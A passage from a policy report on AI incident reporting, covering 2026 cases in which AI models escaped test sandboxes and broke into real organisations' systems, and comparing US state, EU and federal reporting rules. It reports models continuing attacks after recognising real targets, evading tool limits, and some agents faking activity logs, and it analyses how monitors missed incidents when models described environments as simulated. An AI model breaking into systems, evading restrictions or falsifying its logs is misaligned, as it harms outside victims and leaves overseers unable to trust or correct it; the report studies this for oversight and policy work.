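The strongest alternative to several tiers is a single rule that covers only severe events. Staff can learn it quickly, small organisations can afford to comply, and the authority can read every report. Several tiers require more decisions about how to classify events, and organisations may dispute those decisions or choose the tier that requires the least work. If the authority has no staff to analyse lesser events, *B* is close to zero for those events, and collecting reports of them wastes money.

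But a simple line can be easy to evade. Takáts describes how money launderers split large cash deposits into amounts below $10,000. Because of such weaknesses, the US introduced discretionary reports of suspicious activity in 1996 and deliberately left "suspicious" vague. An organisation can similarly describe several related failures as separate minor ones, though it can't always split an incident this way.

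The larger problem is that a high threshold produces too little evidence to judge whether it is set correctly. In the first example, it would bring in about nine reports a year, all after serious harm had occurred. It would provide no estimate of how many near misses preceded them or how many serious failures went unnoticed. The hospital studies also give reason to doubt that severity alone makes people record events reliably.

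A high threshold is still a sensible choice for immediate notice, especially in a new field where the authority has few staff and poor estimates of *q*. From the start, it needs to be paired with a duty to keep searchable logs of lesser events and a small random audit of them. These take far less work than individual reports and preserve the evidence the authority would need to lower the threshold later. Without the logs, even a well-funded authority could not measure what the original threshold had missed.

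## What did AI developers find when they searched their old logs in 2026?

On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began searching the logs of its past cybersecurity tests because a company had noticed an attack by another developer's models. By the next day Anthropic had found three cases in which its own models had broken into real organisations' systems, and in August it found a fourth, from January. It had not known about any of them before the search.

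### A victim noticed first

Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's testing. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and carried out the attack.

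This attack was easier to notice than most because it involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and targeted an AI company. A few actions against a small business might have gone unnoticed, and then no victim's announcement would have prompted either developer to investigate.

Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, which may have been an earlier sign of trouble. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI research group, published an outside investigation, which OpenAI had limited to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a shared message board, about 700 joined the attack, and some faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security failures extended, or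 how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

Their report therefore can't establish when OpenAI first knew enough to act, which is the date that matters under a knowledge trigger. If the activity in May was an early sign of the same problem, the warning was at least six weeks old by mid-July. If it was unrelated, OpenAI may have had nothing to act on until much later. The faked logs also make it harder to rely on a search of old logs, which only works if they record what happened. Investigators also need the victim's logs when an agent can alter its own.

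METR has broader terms for its investigation of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic says the agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two organisations can extend it.

### Three incidents in a day

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving six runs, four of them against the same organisation. The earliest dated from April. The tests should have been sealed off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had realised this.

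The April break-in went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, but Anthropic found it within about a day of starting to look, so for most of the delay nobody was searching. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have found the problem sooner by checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the logs in real time or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly.

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In all four runs against the same organisation, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was a real system, and the attack continued. Anyone who read one of those transcripts to the end would probably have seen that something was wrong.

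Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins, so waiting for victims to complain would not have revealed them. Anthropic is the only source for this account, which news reports such as *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) repeat, and it did not name the organisations.

In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package within an hour, but nobody seems to have traced it to an AI developer's test until Anthropic searched its logs. As with the police tip in the spam folder, an outside system handled the event correctly but treated it as something ordinary, in this case malware.

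### The files that the first search left out

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while assembling transcripts to give to METR. It came across a set that the first search had not covered, from tests that also had internet access. One transcript recorded a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

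The first search missed the January transcript because it did not include the right files. There is no evidence that the search examined the transcript and classified it as harmless, so a better detector would not have helped. Anthropic needed a complete list of the tests that could reach the internet, ideally compiled from network records instead of transcripts. The July report had described the 141,006 runs as those in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The exact figure made the search look complete even though it had left out relevant files.

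Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs of agents working under other agents, and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This makes it much less likely that another large set of relevant files went unsearched. But the search could still have missed a break-in if the first stage did not flag its transcript, or if Claude misjudged it in the second stage. Reading a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would do little to show whether the first stage missed any, because break-ins are so rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than four of those transcripts recorded break-ins, reviewers would have to read about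 250 million of them, find no break-ins and make no mistakes. Planting artificial incidents in the logs would take far less work and would test both stages.

### A detector that missed what it saw

Anthropic ran its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents, which was close to a planted test. One monitor, which checks logs after the event mainly for sabotage and recklessness, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

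The same monitor would have caught the incident involving an unreleased research model, but only because that model eventually acknowledged the harm in writing. The monitor did not flag the actions or their results on their own. In both incidents, detection depended on how the model described its actions. A record built with such a monitor would contain too many incidents that models acknowledge compared with those they explain away in their reasoning.

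Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating anything either version flagged, would have caught all three incidents. This approach would also produce more false alarms, and three incidents are too few to show whether it would work in general.

Another of Anthropic's tools, a classifier that blocks cyberattacks in some of its released products, would have stopped all three incidents. But it would also flag legitimate tests, because it reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise, before the model had done anything. Anthropic does not use it in cybersecurity evaluations because it raises so many alarms.

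Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but it tested them on incidents it already knew about. The monitors need to catch those incidents, but doing so doesn't show how they would perform on an unfamiliar kind of failure.

### How many break-ins might remain?

Applying capture–recapture to Anthropic's searches gives an estimate that deserves little weight. The first search found three incidents, and the wide scan found those three and one more. The basic formula gives a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, and Chapman's version also gives four, which would mean that no incidents remain undiscovered.

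The estimate of four incidents is uncertain, even though the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The formula gives zero because the second search found all three incidents that the first had found. But a search with only a 37% chance of finding each incident would still find all three about 5% of the time. At that detection rate, finding four incidents would imply a total of about 11.

The method also requires both searches to cover the same files, but the first search did not include the transcript of the January incident, so it could not have found that incident. In the files that both searches covered, each found the same three incidents, so the estimate for those files is three. The January incident cannot be used to estimate how often either search misses an incident in the files it covers.

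The searches were also not independent. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wide scan, and it would presumably have adjusted a scan that failed to find them. Both searches used AI to read transcripts from the same company, so a transcript that looked harmless in one might well look harmless in the other. This dependence makes the estimate too low. Four is therefore a minimum for Anthropic's own logs and can't be applied to other developers.

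METR could do a better second search if it chose its own files and used its own methods before looking at Anthropic's list. Any incident METR found that Anthropic had missed would be direct evidence of how much Anthropic overlooks in its searches.

### Milder cases, and a change of mind

Anthropic's September result covered only incidents as serious as the four break-ins. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was already 53 days old when the company published that result on 9 September, but Anthropic did not discover it until the end of the month. On 9 October Anthropic described four milder kinds of unintended action:

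- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. Some involved US government websites. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which did not process them.

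Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins. That seems right for an incomplete form, but less clearly so for commands run on someone else's server, which many security teams would also call a break-in. A different reviewer might have put that case in the September report. The count of milder incidents also depends on judgement, since the 20 applications could be counted as one incident or 20.

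Anthropic also changed its explanation of the break-ins within six weeks. On 30 July it said they were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. In a September assessment, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. An official who classified the incidents by cause in July would have filed them as configuration errors and then had to reopen the entries in September.

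### How long discovery and notice took

Other developers also had incidents that took months to become public. Mission Local describes a case from May in which autonomous agents took over a German website. The case became public in early September, when Reuters linked it to OpenAI. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach involving the country's Medicare portal, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

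The table lists the lags for these cases. They end at different points, so they are not directly comparable.

| Case | Lag | What the lag runs to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in, January | 6–8 months | Developer's discovery | Anthropic |
| Gemini's breach of three companies, May | About 4 months | Developer's confirmation | TechRadar |
| German website, May | 3–4 months | Press report | Mission Local |
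| Earliest of Anthropic's first three break-ins, April | 12–16 weeks | Developer's discovery | Anthropic |
| Australian Medicare portal | 84 days | Notice to the victim | TechRadar |
| False police tip, 18 July | 72 days | Developer's discovery | The Pulse of NH |
| Hugging Face, July | Days | Victim's own detection | KQED |

The Medicare and Gemini figures are less certain than the others because they come from an opinion article by an executive at a security company, though the article's figure of 72 days for the police tip matches the dates the police gave. Mission Local also reports that Meta's AI systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, but it gives no dates for calculating a lag.

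Judging by the table, developers seem to have given notice fairly quickly once they had found an incident and decided to tell the victim. Anthropic contacted the organisations in its first three cases after three days and the police after nine. The Medicare figure doesn't show how much of the 84 days passed before OpenAI discovered the breach, so it could reflect slow detection, slow notice or both.

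Long lags can also mean that the victim's evidence is gone. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. With that retention period, the Philadelphia police would have had nine days left to examine their logs, and the Australian authorities six. Logs of the January break-in would have been gone by the time Anthropic discovered it. The developer might still have its own logs, but the victim would have no independent way to check the developer's account.

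### What the jump in disclosures shows

Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing, by TechRadar's count. The author's own tally, from company reports and other documented cases, is over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. Almost no such incidents were public before July, and KQED described the Hugging Face attack as one of the first publicly disclosed cases of frontier models attacking another company on their own.

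The earlier record was badly incomplete. Someone who checked it on 15 July would have missed several incidents that had already happened: Anthropic's January and April break-ins, the German website incident and, if TechRadar is right, Gemini's breaches of three companies. KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind and Meta did not mean they had had no such incidents, and both companies had disclosed some by October.

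Outsiders also found some of the cases, though they can usually see only the actions that reach them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Insider reports that the research lab Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents thought to be linked to OpenAI.

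Developers started searching for incidents, journalists started asking about them, and some disclosures prompted others. This raised the probability that an incident would be recorded, even if it was months old, so the jump does not show that AI models began to misbehave more often in July.

There may have been a real increase as well. All four of Anthropic's known break-ins date from 2026, although the company began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025. Newer models may be better at breaking into real systems or more willing to do so. Anthropic may also have run more tests, or the misconfiguration may have appeared only later. Four cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

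It is also unclear what to divide the incidents by. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. Neither rate is the chance that a model will attack a real system when it has the opportunity, because many of those runs and transcripts offered no opportunity. In August, US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its authorised container. Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote on 2 September that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

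A developer could learn more about the trend by searching random samples of logs from each quarter since early 2025, using the same method each time. It would need to count the runs with working internet access in each sample and look for milder events too, since break-ins are too rare to show up in a sample. The search would still miss some incidents, but if it missed a similar share every quarter, a rise in the rate would be much better evidence that the models' behaviour had changed.

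## What must AI developers report today, and what falls below the line?

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already required developers to report critical safety incidents. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold". New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition, so their laws have the same gap. The EU's rules cover more kinds of event. The US federal government has so far relied on a demand of uncertain legal force and on voluntary practices.

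### California's four categories

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. According to the definitions in CounselStack's copy of the law, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changing or copying them out, that results in death or bodily injury;
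- harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

All but the last of SB 53's incident categories require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the law would not require the developer to tell the state unless somebody was hurt as a result.

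A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
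- evading the control of its developer or user.

If an unsupervised model caused $900 million of damage and injured nobody, the developer would have to report the incident only if the deception category applied. The list of definitions includes neither "loss of control" nor "deceptive techniques", so developers have to interpret both terms themselves.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting section, also on CounselStack, requires only four things in the report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the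 report when it learns more but doesn't have to, so the state may never receive the results of an investigation.

The section sets no limit on the age of an incident. A developer that finds a qualifying event from two years ago must report it, but the section doesn't require anyone to search old logs. Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim could tell the state about an attack the developer missed. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

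From January 2027, the office must also give the legislature and governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with identifying details removed. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. If very few events qualify, the summary will be almost empty, and legislators could mistake that for evidence that little has gone wrong.

### The Hugging Face attack, element by element

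Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested it against this definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The three harm categories did not apply, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. That left the deception category, which requires an incident to meet all three of its elements.

**Deception against the developer.** The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This could count as deceiving OpenAI, or the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the deception element much easier to satisfy.

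**The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** The attack began during an evaluation that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking skills in an isolated environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the evaluation was not meant to elicit deception or an attack on a real company, so this element is arguably satisfied too. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation", which overstates the exemption. It applies only to the deception category, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour.

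Arnold and Llerena consider a material increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking skills make a model's potential actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in capability. A break-in that does limited harm also falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

One could reasonably argue the opposite, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and this incident involved both. An attack on a real company is also stronger evidence of danger than a high score on a hacking test. But the law requires a material increase in the risk of very large losses, and we can't tell from one break-in how likely those losses are. The incident may or may not meet that requirement, so the duty to report remains in doubt even after the finding about faked logs.

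Arnold and Llerena object more generally that a developer may need to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous. Incident reports are supposed to help authorities answer those questions, but here the developer has to answer them before it knows whether it must report. The SEC's materiality test has a similar weakness, because the company that would have to report an incident also decides whether it is material.

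### California's defence

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the emergency office's homeland security division, said the attack fell below the threshold. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, when the public evidence of deception was weaker. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

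That is a fair principle. If a criminal tricks a developer's payroll department into paying a false invoice, the state would learn nothing about frontier models from a report. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, a developer's own models escaped a test and attacked another company. A rule could cover such attacks without covering payroll fraud. The form is also short, so most of the burden on developers would come from working out which events qualify, and the current definition makes that difficult.

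At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An absence of reports could mean that no incident qualified or that developers failed to report incidents that did. Outside audits could help the state tell the difference, but SB 53 does not require them. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack.

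### New York and Illinois change the clock

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties under Illinois's SB 315 start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws use the definition in California's SB 53, so it is equally unclear whether they would have covered the Hugging Face attack. They differ from SB 53 mainly in when the reporting period begins and how long it lasts.

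| Law | Knowledge trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours | State oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

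*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes New York's two triggers, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes Illinois's. Both states, like California, shorten the deadline to 24 hours when danger is imminent. In New York, that notice goes to an appropriate authority such as the police, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

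Suppose all three laws are in force. On 1 March a developer finds logs that give it good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred, and on 20 March it finishes its investigation and confirms the incident. Illinois would require a report by 4 March. New York would require one by 4 March if the deadline runs from reasonable belief, or by 23 March if it runs from the developer's determination. The earlier date seems the better reading, because a developer will nearly always have a reasonable belief before it makes a determination, so counting from the determination would make the reasonable-belief trigger pointless.

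California's deadline would be 16 March if finding the logs counts as discovery. A developer might argue that it discovered a *critical safety incident* only when it confirmed one, which would move the deadline to 4 April. The NRC's guidance avoids this problem for nuclear plants by starting the reporting period when a technician first sees the fault.

Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors, which New York's law does not clearly require. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditors must evaluate whether developers substantially comply with the law and assess their internal controls. Because the law requires incident reporting, an auditor would have grounds to look for incidents that the developer should have reported. Based on Laube and Böhme's model, these audits could matter more than a shorter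 deadline.

New York will receive some information about unreleased models even when no incident has to be reported. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. California has a similar confidential process. These assessments could reveal a problem before it causes harm, but a summary of expected risks is a poor substitute for an account of what a model did.

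### The EU's broader definition

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

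The EU's definition of a serious incident still depends on an outcome but is far broader than California's. It has no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and indirect harm counts. If a chatbot's advice contributed to a user's death, the death could be a serious incident under EU law. In California, the developer would have to report it only if it also involved something like a loss of control.

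Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. They must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Developers can choose to sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act.

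| Deadline for the initial report | What the model's involvement led to |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own |
| 10 days | A death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations |

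The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event is enough, so the developer can't wait for proof.

The five-day category matters most for the incidents of 2026 because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It could cover the attack on Hugging Face and the more serious of Anthropic's break-ins, depending on what counts as "serious". OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but the law may not have required it to. The Act applies these duties to models placed on the EU market, and it is debatable whether they extend to an unreleased model in an internal test.

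Under the Code, a developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. No final report is due if the incident is never resolved. Suppose a developer learns of a serious cybersecurity breach on 1 March and resolves it on 1 September. The first report is due by 6 March, but the final report, with the full analysis of causes, may not arrive until 31 October.

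The four-weekly updates keep some record of open cases. But an official who studied only final reports would know least about the incidents that took longest to close, so the AI Office should include the initial and intermediate reports in any analysis.

The Code does not require developers to report a near miss by itself. When they report a serious incident, they must include patterns that may be connected to it, such as data on near misses.

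Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets separate rules for providers of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring or education. Once the Act's requirements for such systems apply, these providers must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first. The developer of a general-purpose model comes under Article 73 only if it also provides a high-risk system.

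### The White House demand

After Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and its models' visa applications in October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers report such incidents immediately. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The group called notification and repair a national security duty and "not optional", according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. It warned that the administration would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, and called for full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement.

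The legal force of this demand is unclear. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the report of the statement did not specify how the government would check compliance or what sanctions it might impose. A White House statement can put considerable pressure on companies that want federal contracts or goodwill, but a penalty would need a legal basis beyond the statement.

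"Immediately" is also ambiguous when a developer finds an incident months later. Anthropic's models submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, and Anthropic found the incidents in late September. If officials measure delay from discovery, Anthropic could still have given prompt notice. If they measure it from the date of the incident, a developer could already be late when it discovers the incident, which would discourage developers from searching old logs.

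### What the federal practices ask for

On 16 October three federal agencies published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. NIST is the federal standards institute, and the NSA is an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity. The document defines two kinds of event:

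- An *SI control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit.
- An *SI control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Neither definition requires harm, and a control incident "may or may not affect an external party". If an agent escaped a test environment and then did nothing, many safety specialists would call that a near miss, but these agencies could call it an incident. The Hugging Face attack clearly fits the definition. The false police tip probably does too, since the agencies' examples include unauthorised communications with outsiders. A policy can also be implicit, so the tip could still count even though Anthropic had not forbidden form submissions.

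The main uncertainty is what counts as "significant". The agencies ask each organisation to establish its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Two developers could therefore classify the same kind of event differently. The scope is also unclear because the NSA's announcement describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" (NSA, 2026), which would exclude some contained events that the joint document includes.

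The definition also excludes some attacks that victims could not distinguish from those it covers. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If somebody hides malicious instructions in a web page and an agent follows them and enters another company's systems, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. TechRadar criticises this exclusion and points out that the document is written mainly for organisations running agents, whereas the victims were not running any when the agents reached them. The exclusion helps separate a model's own behaviour from an outsider's attack, but a developer may need a long investigation to tell which it was.

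National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. Developers should also meet any legal duties to report to CISA and law enforcement. After that, the agencies ask them to share control incidents and near misses voluntarily with NIST's AI centre and the NSA's AI security centre. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, as well as any damage to a system.

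The legal duties to report to CISA are narrower than this list might suggest. The proposed CIRCIA rule would require the organisation that suffers an incident to report it. If the rule applied to an attack by a developer's model, the victim would have to report the attack, even though the developer might be the only one that knew the model was responsible.

The agencies also recommend practices that would improve the evidence behind the reports: keeping tamper-resistant logs, investigating whether similar agents were involved or had the same control failures, and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. This investigation is the closest the document comes to a look-back duty, but it begins only after somebody has found an incident. The agencies also want developers to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST,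 NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Voluntary practices can still have legal consequences. National Law Review predicts that courts and others will use these practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A developer that ignored the practices might therefore find it harder to defend itself after an incident, even though no agency could fine it for ignoring them.

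SB 53 also lets California's emergency office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting standards substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, but would violate California law by failing to meet it. The October practices seem a poor candidate because they make reports to NIST and the NSA voluntary. A later federal document with firm deadlines could fit better.

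### Proposed changes

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

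The word "could" in the proposal would bring in some events that did no harm, and a duty to monitor would make it harder for developers to avoid reports by not looking. But the conduct would have to threaten both security controls and confidential information. The false police tip threatened neither, and the visa applications went through a public form. An agent that damaged a company's systems without exposing confidential information might also fall outside the definition.

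OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. SB 53 requires the state to revisit the law every year, so the proposal could return. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that had followed the bill, welcomed the specific request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

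A Senate bill would impose reporting rules on large AI contractors to the Defense Department (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it as S. 5601 on 29 September. It would cover companies that have or seek at least $100 million in defence contracts for AI, if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that has (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*).

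These contractors would have to tell the department about any confirmed or suspected material incident that compromised the security of their models, such as theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. They would submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that presented an acute national security risk. Unlike SB 53, the bill would therefore cover the theft of model weights even if nobody was injured.

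Most of the bill concerns attacks on models, but most of the 2026 incidents were attacks or other unauthorised actions by models. The 72-hour rule is broader and covers any "incident or development" that poses an acute risk, but a false tip to a city police department would probably not qualify. The bill was before the Senate Armed Services Committee in October.

NIST also plans to revise its main guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST will examine what information AI incident reports need. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, and Australia has a review under way, but neither requires anyone to report incidents.

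### Five kinds of event under the main rules

This table shows how the laws and practices apply to five kinds of event. The state column includes New York and Illinois, although their laws take effect later than California's. The table omits the White House demand because its scope and legal force are too uncertain to classify.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Federal practices |
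|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Mandatory for death or injury from weight theft or loss of control, and for harm from a catastrophic risk; otherwise generally not covered | Mandatory if it meets Article 3(49) | Voluntary if an agent's uninstructed actions caused it |
| Unauthorised access without harm | Not covered unless the deception category applies | Code signatories commit to report serious cybersecurity breaches; lesser cases generally not covered | Voluntary if the agent acted without instruction |
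| Near miss in testing | Not covered unless the deception category applies | Not covered on its own | Voluntary |
| Old event found late | Mandatory if the event qualifies; the clock starts at discovery, determination or reasonable belief | Mandatory if the event qualifies; under the Code, the clock starts at awareness of the model's involvement | Voluntary |
| Slow cumulative harm | Mostly not covered, since a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident | Mandatory if an incident or malfunction leads to serious harm, even indirectly; hard to apply to gradual effects | Mostly not covered |

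## How should thresholds for AI developers be set?

Most published proposals would require AI developers to report serious harm. They differ in how they treat events that current laws mostly leave out, such as near misses, break-ins that hurt nobody, and failures during training and testing. Those events are also the most likely to be missing from the record, so counting past cases can't resolve these differences.

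### How much should be compulsory?

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposes requiring developers to report near misses. In its September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting duties, yet the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and developers' own disclosures. Kara would extend the duty to training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would have to keep specified data, and independent investigators would examine the more serious incidents and near misses. Developers would then have to plan fixes, show that they had made them and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

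The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for a much narrower duty, with compulsory reports only for precisely defined incidents. The forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, would leave near misses and other early signs to voluntary sharing. It worries mainly that broad rules would bury urgent reports under trivial ones. It also expects companies to share less with each other if sharing could create a duty to report to a regulator.

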